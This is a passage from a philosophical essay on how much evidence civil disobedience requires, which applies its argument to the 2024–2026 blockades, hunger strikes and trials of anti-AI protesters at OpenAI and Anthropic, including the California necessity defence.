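A decision can be reversible even when the harm it risks is not. West Germany's parliament approved the missiles in November 1983, and four years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that eliminated them. Only the war that the protesters feared would have been irreversible, and people disagreed about whether the missiles made it more likely. Similarly, the government can withdraw the plant's licence on any day before the explosion. Someone who calls the licence irreversible is claiming that the plant may explode before the government acts.

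Supporters of the missiles could also argue from irreversibility. They believed the missiles helped deter an attack, so in their view a decision not to deploy them might have led to an irreversible war. When both sides fear a permanent disaster, irreversibility doesn't justify letting either side impose its view. It does give the majority a good reason to listen longer and check more carefully before deciding, and protesters can ask for that through symbolic protest.

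Singer's rule would then limit how long the protesters could keep asking. In March 1983 West German voters had kept in office a government that supported the missiles. A critic of the protests could say that the majority had been asked and had answered. The protesters could reply that people vote on many issues at once, and that only a referendum would have shown what the majority thought about the missiles. This reply seems reasonable for the first few months, but it gets weaker if the protesters would have ignored a referendum too.

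### Raising an alarm is making a claim

So far the sitter's advantage has depended on what her audience does. But she also tells the audience something, and we usually expect people to have grounds for what they tell others.

In *Protest and Speech Act Theory*, Chrisman and Hubbs analyse protest as a speech act in which the protester both expresses opposition to something and calls on someone with power over it to put it right. They compare this with assertion, in which a speaker presents something as true for everyone and takes on a duty, or at least a reason, to defend it or take it back if reasonably challenged. They mention the view that a person is entitled to assert only what she justifiably believes or knows.

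They deny that a protest is essentially an assertion, since people can protest against the colour of a football shirt without claiming any injustice. But they think a protester presumes there are general reasons for her opposition, which would entitle anyone to share it. For the sitter, those reasons are facts about the plant. If it isn't dangerous, and nobody has good grounds for thinking it might be, then nobody has the reasons she presumes. So her protest requires an assertion, even though it isn't simply one.

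As with her placards, Ruth can meet the standard for assertion by claiming a serious risk rather than a certain disaster, so that standard can stay high even when the probability of disaster is low.

A warning is a natural way to make such a claim. Chrisman and Hubbs point out that Cassandra warned the Trojans about the wooden horse even though she didn't persuade them. A ship's lookout who reports a shape that may be an iceberg has done her job even if it turns out to be fog. If she does this every ten minutes, though, the crew will stop paying attention. Protesters who raise poorly supported alarms similarly make it harder for people with better ones to be heard, and this harm is separate from the delay at the plant's doorway.

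Breaking the law can also make a careful claim sound stronger than it is. If a protester goes to jail over the plant, many people will assume she is certain it will explode, whatever her placard says. She could make that misunderstanding less likely by putting "one in ten" on the placard. It would make a worse slogan, and a newspaper might leave it out, but a protester who relies on the public to judge the evidence has a duty not to take advantage of the public's misunderstanding of it.

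Not every protest is an attempt to persuade. The Blog of the APA's *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (2025) argues that saying "no" can be worthwhile even when the protester is pessimistic about changing anything, and gives the example of Bobby Sands, who died on hunger strike in a British prison. That may well be right when the wrong is plain, but the sitter is unsure whether there is any wrong to protest, which is a different doubt from whether a protest will work.

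### Who has to listen?

Openness helps people find mistakes. Russell wrote in his article that Claude Eatherly had dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, but Eatherly commanded the plane that flew ahead to check the weather. Any reader who knew this could have written in to correct him. A saboteur who kept his reasons to himself might have gone on believing the same error for years.

But people may keep acting on a mistake after others have found it. Brownlee's dialogue condition asks protesters not to wilfully ignore replies. The more a protest achieves without anyone's agreement, the more this condition matters, because the protest's safety depends more on the protesters' own willingness to change their minds. A sitter who refuses to listen to the plant's engineers is at fault, but the voters can still hear them and decide that she is wrong, so her refusal doesn't keep the plant closed. When a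 blockader refuses to listen, the gates stay closed until the police arrive, whatever anyone else concludes.

### Blockades that coerce and persuade

Many protests don't fit neatly under either of Dworkin's strategies. A blockade, for example, costs the company money and also gets on the evening news. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lefkowitz and Brownlee think civil disobedients should seek only to persuade. King thought persuasion and coercion went together. After the Montgomery bus boycott, he decided that appeals to conscience weren't enough without "some form of constructive coercive power". *Civil Disobedience — Between Symbolic Politics and Real Confrontation* (2012), on the website Critical Legal Thinking, places civil disobedience between those two poles. Smith has also moved some way from a purely persuasive picture. His *Deliberation in an Age of (Un)Civil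 Resistance* (2020) reconsiders deliberative theories of protest in light of movements whose militant tactics go beyond nonviolent civil disobedience.

If a blockade both persuades and coerces, it is more useful to ask what the blockaders are trying to force than whether the blockade is "really" persuasion, because the second question can't settle how much evidence the blockade needs. King wanted to force negotiations, and people who have to negotiate can still refuse the demands.

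The same is true of an inspection. Suppose the blockader and his friends promise to leave as soon as the owners let independent inspectors in, and to accept what they find. They are coercing the owners, but only into a procedure that can tell a dangerous plant from a safe one. If the inspectors are as accurate as those in the table, two thirds of the resulting closures would be correct. If the blockaders say they will stay until the plant closes for good, only one in ten closures would again be correct.

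The first group still has to justify the wages the workers lose while the owners decide, but it doesn't need evidence strong enough to justify closing the plant. This lower standard applies only if the group names inspectors the owners could also accept.

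## Are blockades of AI laboratories protest or prevention?

Since 2024, a small San Francisco group called Stop AI has been blocking the doors of AI companies, mainly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Its members think these companies may cause human extinction by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI smarter than human experts in every technical field. Informed people disagree about this risk. Stop AI wants the government to close OpenAI and ban AGI permanently, but its members have also talked about stopping the work themselves. How strong their evidence has to be depends partly on whether a blockade was meant to persuade the government to act or to stop the work directly.

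### Blockades, hunger strikes and an occupation

Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had been involved in PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to what it calls dangerous frontier AI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the two men wanted to break the law in protest, which PauseAI explicitly rejects. "I kicked them out," said Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation. They seem to have disagreed about methods rather than the threat. In a 2024 documentary Elmore held up a sign that read "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI", but she wants "democratic change through democratic means".

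Stop AI blocked the road in front of OpenAI on 12 September 2024. According to a notice the group published about its expected trial, it blocked the entrance to another of the company's buildings on 24 September and 21 October. All three dates were weekdays. On Saturday 22 February 2025, protesters chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters shut.

Later that year Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that the protest received wide press coverage but no response from Anthropic or Google DeepMind, its other target. In December he went to jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. Stop AI later said that it had removed both its founders, including Reichstadter, during 2025.

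Other groups broke the law in 2026. On 10 August, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. Police ended the occupation after two hours and arrested 13 people (Wilkins 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November in the largest public offering ever. Over 100 people gathered outside the company's offices, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) reports that dozens of them sat or stood in the doorway from about noon, and that police made arrests at about 2:30. Reichstadter was among the four people arrested, according to Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026).

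Four days later, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. He reached his tenth day on 2 December, according to Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026).

Most people who protest against AI companies break no law. In March 2026 the group Stop the AI Race marched past Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and its organiser told Futurism it was the biggest AI safety protest in US history. Hunter (2026) photographed another large march that July in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*. In October activists in 50 American cities walked out to demand that Congress regulate AI, although KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) counted only about two dozen outside OpenAI. Anyone who blocks a laboratory's entrance therefore has to explain what the blockade adds to a lawful march that hundreds of people could join.

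Some of the lawbreakers acted on grievances unrelated to extinction. The students in Washington complained about jobs, drinking water and the industry's money in politics, and some held signs saying "OpenAI bought my Senator". On the day of Anthropic's share offering, police in New York arrested at least four people who had rushed to block the front door of the Nasdaq exchange. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* that they objected to the risk to ordinary people's pensions and to the company's part in surveillance and war. Nobody can look up the answer to whether AGI would kill everyone, as a student can with a company's election spending, so these grievances need different evidence from a fear of extinction.

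### The locked doors on 22 February 2025

Stop AI posted an invitation to a "legal protest" from 2 to 4 p.m. The group also announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The two statements are compatible if most of the crowd was meant to stay within the law while a few broke it.

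The invitation began with Suchir Balaji and raised extinction second. Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, had accused the company of breaking copyright law and had since died. The authorities had ruled his death a suicide, but his parents disputed this, and the protesters wanted the FBI to investigate. The invitation stated as fact that someone had killed him. Kirchner was more careful on the day. Golden Gate Xpress' *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji* reports that he said only that there was "potential for that" and that the case needed a full investigation. As with the sitter's placards, his more cautious claim needed much less evidence and still supported the demand for an investigation.

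About 35 people came, and KQED recorded what the founders said. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn a plan to "put our bodies on the line" and try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI. He invited anyone who agreed to join "this act of civil disobedience". Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to use nonviolent direct action against what he called an imminent threat to their lives. He then locked a steel chain through the door handles and sat down in front with several others.

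The offices were closed that Saturday. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. The protesters refused. Officers arrested three of the five people at the entrance, then cut the chain with bolt cutters.

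### Aim, effect and audience

Going by what the founders said that day, the blockade was preventive direct action. Kirchner wanted to prevent OpenAI from building something, and Reichstadter wanted to stop a threat. But the demands in the invitation were addressed to the US government, and Stop AI also asks governments for the ban in its written proposal. The demand about Balaji can't have been preventive in the same sense, because he had already died.

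The choice of a Saturday also counts against the founders' description. People who expected a chain to stop OpenAI's work would surely have used it when staff were coming in, though Saturday may have been when most supporters were free. Even so, Reichstadter later defended the whole series of blockades by saying that they "have gotten attention around the world", which is how one would measure a protest's success.

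The protesters' refusal to move may suggest that they were trying to prevent the lab's work, since people could have heard them almost as well from the pavement as from the doorway. But they could also have been seeking publicity. Bertrand Russell thought campaigners against nuclear weapons had to break the law because the press was getting used to lawful marches, and Stop AI could say the same about its own protests. Three arrests probably made a better story than 35 people with signs. If so, the protesters stayed in the doorway because they wanted to be arrested, and it hardly mattered whether the doors opened.

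As prevention, the blockade had practically no chance of working. It kept nobody from a desk that day, any employee with a laptop could work at home, and the computers that train AI models don't stop when someone locks a lobby. A weekday blockade might cause some delay, and when extinction is at stake even a tiny delay can look immensely valuable. Suppose a blockade costs 500 employees two hours each, or 1,000 hours in total, and suppose AGI really is going to kill all eight billion people. If the blockade postpones this by one second, people gain eight billion seconds of life between them, or about 2.2 million hours. The threshold formula then gives

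*H* / (*H* + *B*) = 1,000 / (1,000 + 2,200,000),

or about 1 in 2,200. Someone who thought extinction far less likely than almost any worried expert does could apparently still justify the blockade.

Nobody can predict the effect of a blockade to the nearest second. It might annoy a legislator who had been thinking of voting for regulation, or lead the company to move its most important staff somewhere more secure. If the blockade brought the disaster forward by one second, *B* would be minus 2.2 million hours, and no probability of extinction could justify it. Rival companies would also carry on working, so delaying OpenAI might not delay AGI at all. The answer depends on whether the blockade helps or hurts, which is what the protesters are least able to know, even though the size of the threat makes the calculation look decisive.

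The blockade was much more likely to achieve something by getting attention. The founders wanted the government to act and the public to join in. One of the arrested men, Derek Allen, called out on his way to the police van that people "can do exactly what I'm doing right now", and that something could happen if enough of them did. He was trying to persuade people, but partly to help block doors rather than to vote for a ban. Russell's campaign had the same mixture of aims. If enough people accepted Allen's invitation, they could stop OpenAI without convincing a majority.

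So the February blockade was mainly a protest, though the participants described it as prevention and may well have believed it was.

### How the actions compare

The table scores the main kinds of action against the four usual features of civil disobedience.

| Action | Communicative | Public | Nonviolent | Accepts punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday blockades of OpenAI, 2024 | Partly, since they were also meant to stop work | Yes, with notice in October | Yes, but coercive | Submitted to arrest, planned to contest the charges |
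| Chained doors, February 2025 | Mainly | Yes, with notice | Yes, though a chain carries its own risks | Submitted to arrest, contested the charges |
| Lobby occupation in Washington, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Risked arrest knowingly |
| Blocked doorway at Anthropic, November 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes, but coercive | Stayed until police made arrests |
| Hunger strikes | Yes | Yes | Yes, towards others | Usually nothing to punish |
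| Lawful marches | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing to punish |

The hunger strikes meet much of the definition of civil disobedience but fall outside it, because going without food outside an office is not in itself a crime. Of the criminal acts, the lobby occupation fits the definition best, even though the students' grievance was unrelated to extinction. All the blockades were public. Stop AI gave OpenAI the date, time and place in October 2024, which satisfies even Rawls's demand for fair notice.

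People sitting in a doorway can get up if there is a fire, but a locked chain stays in place until someone finds the key or bolt cutters. If a guard or cleaner was inside OpenAI's building, the chain could have endangered them, even if everyone outside was peaceful. The protesters needed to know that the building had other exits, regardless of how dangerous AI is.

The actions differ most in the "Communicative" column, which is also the hardest to score because people at the same blockade can want different things. At Anthropic in November, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who was helping to block the entrance, said of self-improving AI that "we have to stop it" and called the building a crime scene. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs a nonprofit that studies AI safety, said the next step was for governments to forbid such work. Ladish was asking governments to decide, while Sorgen seems to have made up her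 mind already, although she too spoke to reporters and so gave other people a chance to disagree.

### Persuading companies or wearing them down

Dworkin distinguishes between persuading a majority and making its policy too troublesome to continue. That distinction can be applied to the blockades, although their immediate targets are companies. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, in which an organiser set out the plan for October 2024, claims that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres, which would be prevention. It also says that barricading OpenAI would burden the company as a "thorn" in its side. The only persuasive aims it gives are to raise public attention and show worried people that they could act.

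The organiser seems to have doubted the first, and added that stopping AI would take many communities working together. But the group meant to return to the gate after each arrest until a court kept its members in jail. Under a plan like that, the blockaders would accept only agreement from the company or the public. It resembles the blockade that lasts until the plant closes for good, where success depends more on the blockaders' stamina than on whether they are right.

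*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* defends escalating to direct action against the places, groups or property causing the harm after campaigners have warned of it, powerful interests have ignored them, and demonstrations have failed. Movements often develop this way, but the sequence doesn't justify direct action if people listened and weren't convinced. Even if campaigners were ignored, that doesn't show that protesters may make the decision themselves.

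The February blockade could hardly have forced OpenAI to give in, since the company only had to make a phone call and perhaps spend some time with the police. It could only have worked by persuading people. The November blockade caused real disruption because employees were trying to use the building, but two and a half hours wouldn't change the plans of a company that had just completed a record share offering. The protesters probably chose that day because the press would be watching.

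The hunger strikers take on nearly all the hardship themselves. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Callender demands, among other things, that Anthropic stop developing AI and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. The company would need overwhelming evidence before agreeing to that. But TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Callender listed eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them were met. One is a warning to users that AI might kill everyone.

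That is a far smaller demand, and Anthropic has already conceded much of the factual claim behind it. In its share offering documents, the company warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Pho. Callender is in effect asking it to tell its customers roughly what it told its investors. He needs to show only that customers have as good a reason as investors to know about the risk, not that extinction is likely. A hunger strike is still a strange way to press a modest request, because the pressure it creates has nothing to do with the request's merits. If he came close to dying, Anthropic might give in to save him, whether or not it thought the warning was accurate.

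### Does claiming to prevent deaths raise the standard?

When Reichstadter claimed a right to stop an imminent threat, he was using the language of defence. It seems fair to hold him to the standards of defence, because Stop AI had planned since 2024 to make the same argument in court, by pleading that it broke the law to avert a greater harm. A defender needs good grounds for thinking that the threat is real, that the act will help to stop it and that nothing gentler would work as well.

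If an imminent threat entitles people to block OpenAI's doors on one Saturday, it presumably entitles them to block the doors every day until the threat is over. Stop AI's organiser hoped that a win in court would let the group block offices and data centres "to our heart's content". It probably wouldn't, since a jury's verdict doesn't normally bind later courts. Still, the people who would be shut out of work have a good practical reason to ask for evidence strong enough to justify a continuing blockade, even when the one they face is small.

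Activists who speak of prevention also tend to make accusations. Sorgen called Anthropic's office a crime scene, and Reichstadter ended his hunger strike by condemning a "malignant conspiracy" against the human race. If they are wrong about AI, they have falsely accused several thousand people of taking part in something monstrous. Insulate Britain made no comparable accusation against the drivers it delayed.

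Suppose two women sit in front of OpenAI's chained doors. One hopes that people will read about the protest and reconsider. The other believes she is physically preventing the end of the world. Both obstruct the entrance to the same extent, and both are arrested. If OpenAI's work is harmless, they have wronged the company equally, so it is hard to see why the second woman should need the sort of evidence that would justify breaking someone's arm. She has probably exaggerated what she is doing, which is a fault in what she says and believes but doesn't make her sit-in more harmful.

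Defence doesn't always require strong evidence either. Suppose a woman at a party hides a man's car keys because he may be too drunk to drive. She is protecting other people by coercing him rather than persuading him. A reasonable suspicion seems to be enough, because he loses very little and can have the keys back in the morning. How much evidence a defender needs depends on what she does to the other person, just as it does for a protester.

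But hiding the keys makes sense only if it keeps him off the road. If everyone knows he has a spare set in his pocket, she has inconvenienced him for nothing, however drunk he is. In the February blockade, the protesters locked an office that was already closed. Even if they had been certain that AGI would kill everyone, this wouldn't have prevented it, so their claim to be acting in defence failed regardless of how dangerous AI is.

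The blockade therefore has to be justified as a protest, which required only modest evidence. It did OpenAI little harm, and the protesters could reasonably say that serious people feared a disaster if they had taken some care to check this. They also had to make sure that the chain trapped nobody. The blockade can be justified this way even if the protesters gave a bad argument for it.

Stop AI's plan to keep returning to the gate until OpenAI gave up is much harder to defend. If it had worked, a handful of people would have ended the company's research on their own judgement, and they would have needed evidence good enough to justify that. If it had no real chance of working, they would have had to justify weeks of disruption as a protest, when they could have made the same point on the pavement. Because the group planned the sit-ins as a series, its evidence would have to support the whole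 series, even if each sit-in might seem too mild to require much evidence.

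## What do accepting punishment and standing trial add?

Willingness to face arrest can't do much by itself to make up for weak evidence of a threat. The attacker could wait for the police, as the protester sitting in the plant's doorway does, but the operator would still have a broken arm. Rawls and Martin Luther King nevertheless both thought that willingness mattered a great deal. In 2026, a San Francisco jury tried a protester who said she was ready to go to jail but wanted the jurors to acquit her.

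### Respect for the law

Rawls described civil disobedience as disobedience "within the limits of fidelity to law". He thought that protesters who accept the legal consequences help to convince the majority that they are sincere and are appealing to its sense of justice. King went further in his 1963 letter from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, where he held that someone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly, lovingly and "with a willingness to accept the penalty". In his view, a person who goes to jail to rouse the community's conscience shows the highest respect for law.

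By submitting to the courts, the sitter makes clear that she isn't claiming an exemption from the law, so her neighbours have less reason to feel that she has put herself above them. A saboteur who slips away at night exempts himself from the law, even if he says he respects it. If the plant is safe, though, jailing the sitter doesn't make up for the hour the workers lost.

Accepting the penalty helps most when a protest does little harm beyond breaking the law. The sitter who causes an hour's delay may mostly have to justify breaking the law, so accepting the penalty could noticeably lower the standard of evidence she has to meet. It helps the blockader much less, since the main thing to justify there is the workers' lost wages.

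Brownlee doesn't think fidelity to the legal system should be part of the definition of civil disobedience, because that would exclude Gandhi and perhaps Nelson Mandela, whose aims were revolutionary. But she considers such fidelity a credible condition for defending disobedience in a functioning liberal democracy.

### What does a jail term prove?

In *Civil Disobedience, Costly Signals, and Leveraging Injustice*, Lai (2020) gives a different account of punishment. Lai argues that civil disobedience works mainly as a costly signal, which is a message people can believe because faking it would require a sacrifice, and that most of the sacrifice comes from punishment. A protester who goes to jail is more believable than one who only says she is terrified of the plant, because few people would go to jail over a fear they don't have.

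He concludes from this that the state may have no permissible way to treat protesters whose protest is justified. The state arguably shouldn't punish them. But if it stops doing so, it takes away much of what made people listen to them, and they may then have a better case for uncivil methods.

A jail term is good evidence that the protester means what she says. Whether it is also evidence that she is right depends on what she knows. Suppose voters think there is a one in ten chance that the plant is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then learn that someone has gone to jail over it. By Bayes' rule, they should update like this:

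new odds = old odds × (chance she would risk jail if the plant is dangerous ÷ chance she would risk jail if it is safe).

If she has only read the same published studies as everyone else, she would have gone to jail whether or not the plant was dangerous. The ratio is 1, and the chance of danger stays at one in ten. Suppose instead that she is an engineer at the plant who has seen unpublished tests, and that she would be six times as likely to risk jail after bad tests as after good ones. The odds of danger become 6 to 9, or a 40 per cent chance. Voters learn something new about the plant only from the engineer's willingness to go to jail, although both women serve the same sentence.

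Punishment might still reduce false alarms by discouraging people who don't much care. But those who act anyway will tend to be the most strongly convinced, and people can be deeply convinced on poor evidence. They will also tend to have less to lose. A retired teacher may manage a week in jail fairly easily, while a foreign student could lose her visa. A protester who wants publicity may welcome a short sentence, which makes it less of a burden than it looks.

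If accepting a high enough price could replace evidence, a suicide bomber would need hardly any. Nobody believes that.

### Must a protester stand trial?

Piero Moraro (2018), in *On (Not) Accepting the Punishment for Civil Disobedience*, distinguishes having to answer for an act from being liable to punishment for it. He thinks civil disobedients owe it to their fellow citizens to answer in court the charge that they did wrong. But they needn't accept punishment merely because they broke the law, since their answer may be that they did nothing wrong.

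Daniel Weltman (2020) replies in *Must I Accept Prosecution for Civil Disobedience?* that Moraro doesn't go far enough. He argues that even if people have a duty to answer for what they do, this gives a civil disobedient no reason to undergo prosecution.

Weltman seems right that a courtroom isn't the only place to answer for civil disobedience. The sitter could explain herself to the workers at the gate or at a public meeting. But when people disagree about the threat, a trial has one advantage over both, because a prosecutor whose job is to find holes in her story can question her under oath. That questioning tests whether she is right, which serving a jail term doesn't.

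A trial tests the protester's claims about the threat late, possibly more than a year after the protest. The prospect of a trial can improve her evidence beforehand only if she expects a hard cross-examination and checks her claims with that in mind. The trial can test those claims only if the judge lets the jury hear about the threat.

### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties and one of Stop AI's lead organisers, sat in front of OpenAI's chained doors on 22 February 2025. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that she was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law to avert a greater harm. Mishaan had subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Kaufmyn quoted him as saying that the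 worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us". The court quashed the subpoena in December 2025, but the defence hoped to reissue it.

The jury did hear from Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who has warned about AI for years. A judge doesn't have to admit such testimony in every case about an AI company. In Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a profit-making business, the judge would let Russell discuss only the risks she had found credible, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. Extinction risk has little to do with a company's legal form, whereas it was the whole reason for Kaufmyn's plea.

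The jurors convicted her on all four misdemeanour charges. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdicts on 9 June 2026 and listed the charges as interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) gives the same list. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan said afterwards that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the business interference charge "because of first amendment issues".

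Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, and Mishaan expected her to serve seven of them, starting on 14 August. Begert also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* introduces her as probably the first person imprisoned for protesting against AI development. Reichstadter was jailed earlier for allegedly breaching a court order, so Kaufmyn may be the first to serve a sentence after a trial.

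It isn't clear whether the jury had to decide if the danger from AI justified the blockade. Neither the District Attorney's announcement nor Gazetteer SF mentions whether Begert instructed the jurors on necessity. The Israeli news site ynet, in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), describes the jury as unconvinced that the fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that he did. So does Russell's appearance, because his evidence would have had little bearing on who blocked the door, but judges can admit such evidence for other reasons.

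The verdict doesn't show that the jurors thought AI was safe. If Begert did put a necessity defence to them, they must have rejected at least one part of it, but not necessarily the part about AI. If he didn't, they could have agreed with everything Russell said and still have had to convict.

### Can she accept the consequences and ask for an acquittal?

Before the trial, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she was "willing to accept the consequences", but she then asked the jury to acquit her. Afterwards, she said the verdict had made her "disappointed in humans".

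These positions are consistent if accepting the consequences means accepting the court's decision rather than agreeing with it in advance. Someone can dispute a parking fine and still pay it if she loses. King likewise appealed against his conviction for contempt of court during the Birmingham campaign, lost in the US Supreme Court in 1967 and went back to jail to serve his sentence. On Moraro's view, Kaufmyn did what a civil disobedient should do by coming to court and giving her answer.

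Contesting the charges somewhat reduces the sacrifice that signals sincerity. Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail but guessed that a conviction would bring about 30 days. If she had thought she had an even chance of acquittal, she would have expected to serve 15 days on average, which is still more than most people will give up for a cause they don't believe in.

The kind of defence a protester offers matters more than whether she offers one. She can argue that the police arrested the wrong person without making any claim about AI. But if she pleads necessity, she claims that she was right to break the law, so she can't rely on her sincerity if the jury finds her evidence weak.

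### What a defendant must prove

A defendant who pleads necessity in California admits the offence but asks the jury to acquit her. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the standard jury instruction, sets six conditions, and the defendant must prove that each is more likely than not to be true. The table applies them to the February blockade.

| What the defendant must prove | How the blockade fares |
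|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | Extinction is harm enough, but Stop AI announced the protest beforehand |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | The police offered the protesters the pavement a few feet away |
| She didn't create a greater danger than the one she avoided | A chained door is a small danger compared with extinction, if the blockade would avert any |
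| She actually believed the act was necessary | Her readiness to go to jail supports this |
| A reasonable person would also have believed it | Russell could support the fear of AI, but hardly the idea that chaining a closed office would help |
| She didn't substantially contribute to the emergency | A protester who doesn't build AI should meet this easily |

Accepting punishment helps with only one of the six, whether she really believed what she claims. It does not show that a reasonable person would have agreed with her.

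A defendant may be able to prove a defence on the balance of probabilities even if the disaster he feared was unlikely. Suppose a man speeds to hospital with a friend who has chest pains, and only one in ten such pains turns out to be a heart attack. A reasonable person might well think he had to hurry. He has to prove that this belief was, more likely than not, reasonable, and he may be able to do that even though his friend was probably fine. A one in ten chance of extinction could be enough in the same way, if the other conditions held.

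The requirements of the necessity defense are hard to meet when the act is symbolic. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, which applies to federal courts in the western United States, requires that the defendant reasonably expected her conduct to prevent the harm. The speeding driver can say that he expected to reach the hospital, but Kaufmyn could hardly say that she expected to stop AGI by sitting outside an office on a Saturday.

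### Why planning counted against the chicken rescuers

A judge can refuse to let the jury consider a necessity defense if the defendant lacks substantial evidence for any one of the six conditions. In *People v. Hsiung*, issued on 30 April 2026, the California Court of Appeal applied this rule to Wayne Hsiung, a lawyer who co-founded the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere.

In May 2018 Hsiung and several hundred other activists went onto an egg farm in Sonoma County, where they filmed the hens and carried off several they thought were suffering. The next year, activists from the group took ducks from another farm while others locked themselves to the processing line. Hsiung advised them but didn't take part. The trial judge ruled that necessity doesn't cover harm to animals, and the jury convicted him of conspiracy and two counts of trespass.

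The appeal judges held that Hsiung had not shown an emergency, and they didn't decide whether necessity can cover animals. They quoted a dictionary that defines an emergency as an unforeseen situation calling for immediate action. Hsiung had said that "these were not hasty decisions", and the activists had consulted lawyers, hired a vet, trained their teams and timed both actions to coincide with an animal rights conference.

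The judges also doubted that Hsiung had run out of legal options. He said he had contacted the authorities dozens of times without result, but he had never filed the kind of sworn complaint that can lead a magistrate to order a search. The judges quoted a 1985 ruling against people who had trespassed at a nuclear missile factory. That court wrote that people who defy the law "must be prepared to bear the short-term consequences" and hope that historians will be kind.

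The reasoning about planning is hard to reconcile with Bryan's duty to check. Hsiung could say that his preparation met that duty, but in court it helped to show that there was no emergency. A protester who rushed into the barn after seeing one video would have looked more like someone responding to an emergency, though she would have had much worse grounds for going in.

The judges could reply that anyone with time to plan a trespass has time to try the law first. That is often true, but having time doesn't guarantee that a lawful option would work. If a river is going to flood a village in three weeks and the owner of the only sluice gate refuses to open it, the villagers have plenty of time to plan a trespass but may have no lawful way to save their homes.

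The point about untried remedies seems stronger, and it may become a problem for people who blockade AI companies. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). According to *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026), they want a court to freeze frontier AI development. Kaufmyn couldn't have waited for this case in February 2025, but anyone who chains a door now will have to explain why they didn't wait for it.

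She might answer that the case is hopeless. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubt that anyone can sue to prevent such a disaster. California's courts do recognize that a remedy can be available in law but useless in practice. In a 1974 case that the Hsiung judges discuss, an inmate escaped from prison because other prisoners were about to attack her sexually. The court held that a prisoner in that position could plead necessity if a history of futile complaints had made further ones pointless.

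That court also required the prisoner to report to the authorities as soon as she was safe. Her surrender is good evidence of why she fled, because a woman who turns herself in the next morning was probably running from the attack and not from her sentence. A protester's surrender doesn't help show whether the threat is real, because people who are wrong about AI are just as ready to be arrested.

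### An honest mistake about the law

Hsiung lost on necessity, but the California Court of Appeal held that the jury should have heard about a law professor's written opinion that he had carried to the egg farm. The professor had wrongly concluded that necessity would protect people who rescued sick animals there. Two of Hsiung's convictions, for conspiracy and for trespassing with the intention of interfering with a lawful business, were for offences that require a specific criminal intent. If he honestly believed that necessity made his acts lawful, he may have lacked that intent.

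The prosecution had argued that nobody can think his act is lawful while thinking he has no choice but to break the law. The judges called this logic flawed. A person can know that trespass is normally a crime and still believe that the law permits it this once. They reversed both convictions, which leaves the prosecution free to try him again, but upheld a third, for refusing to leave the property. They didn't decide whether his belief was honest.

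So the careful preparation that ruined his claim of an emergency became his best evidence of good faith.

California's Attorney General objected strongly to the opinion. *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026) quotes his office as writing, "In short, a belief in necessity is now a defense." The office feared that defendants could escape conviction by appealing to their own sense of justice. But *Results from the petition conference of 7/29/2026* (Supreme Court of California, 2026) lists the case among those the court declined to review, and the court also refused to remove the opinion's status as precedent.

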